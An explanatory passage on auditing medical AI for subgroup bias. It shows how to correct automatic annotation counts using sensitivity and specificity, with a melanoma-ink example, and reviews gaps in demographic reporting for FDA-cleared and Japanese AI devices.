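A hospital may have automatic annotations for every image and expert labels for a small random sample. The sample gives the model's sensitivity and specificity for the concept, which the auditor can use to correct its counts:

true share = (annotated share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the ink example, a model with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity for ink flags it in 40% of the missed melanomas and 18.6% of the detected ones.

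| | Annotated share | Corrected share | Melanomas with ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 0.40 | (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 0.50 | 24 of 48 |
| Detected | 0.186 | (0.186 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 0.143 | 36 of 252 |

The corrected counts recover the miss rates of 40% and 10%. This assumes the expert is right and the model makes mistakes at the same rate in the sample as in the other images. A sample from one hospital may not be enough to correct annotations from another.

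The auditor also has to estimate the error rates separately for missed and detected melanomas. In the example, the careless reviewer's sensitivity was 100% for the missed melanomas and 50% for the detected ones. Correcting each group with its own sensitivity removes the false gap. Correcting both with the overall sensitivity of 60% leaves a false gap of 17 points, slightly larger than before the correction.

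Small samples make the correction unreliable. If the model finds the ink in 14 of 20 inked images that the expert has labelled, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 48% to 85%. Poor annotations make this worse because the formula then divides by a smaller number. If the model's sensitivity is 40%, for example, it divides by 0.3 instead of 0.6. When there are only a few dozen errors, it is usually better to have an expert label them all and use the model only for the much larger group of correct predictions.

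### What developers report

Buyers of commercial products often can't find out even basic characteristics of the patients the products were tested on. In *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues reviewed 692 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only 3.6% of the approvals, about 25 devices, reported race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not report the age of the study subjects. Comparing performance across patient groups would also require results for each group, and only 46.1% of the approvals gave detailed performance results of any kind.

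Reporting may be somewhat better for more recent approvals. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices from 2024 and found race or ethnicity reported for 15.5% and sex for 43.5%. But the two reviews may have counted differently. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no bias assessment for 91.3% of devices.

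The problem also exists outside the United States. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the approved products it examined in Japan gave results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three gave results by scanner manufacturer. One of these, a lung nodule detector, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the reporting standard for models that predict a diagnosis or outcome. Bissoto and colleagues cite it for its emphasis on detailed subgroup analyses. *FUTURE-AI* (2025), written by 117 experts from 50 countries, covers development and use as well as reporting. Its 30 recommendations include systematic checks for bias and continued risk assessment throughout a system's life.

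A developer can't report results by skin tone if nobody recorded it. Under a set of 29 international recommendations described by the health technology outlet HTN, people who compile a dataset should list any groups they know are missing and explain why. An auditor could similarly report, for each attribute, how many images have a recorded value, where the annotations came from and how blanks were handled. A hospital could then tell whether an audit found no difference between skin tones or lacked the data to look for one.
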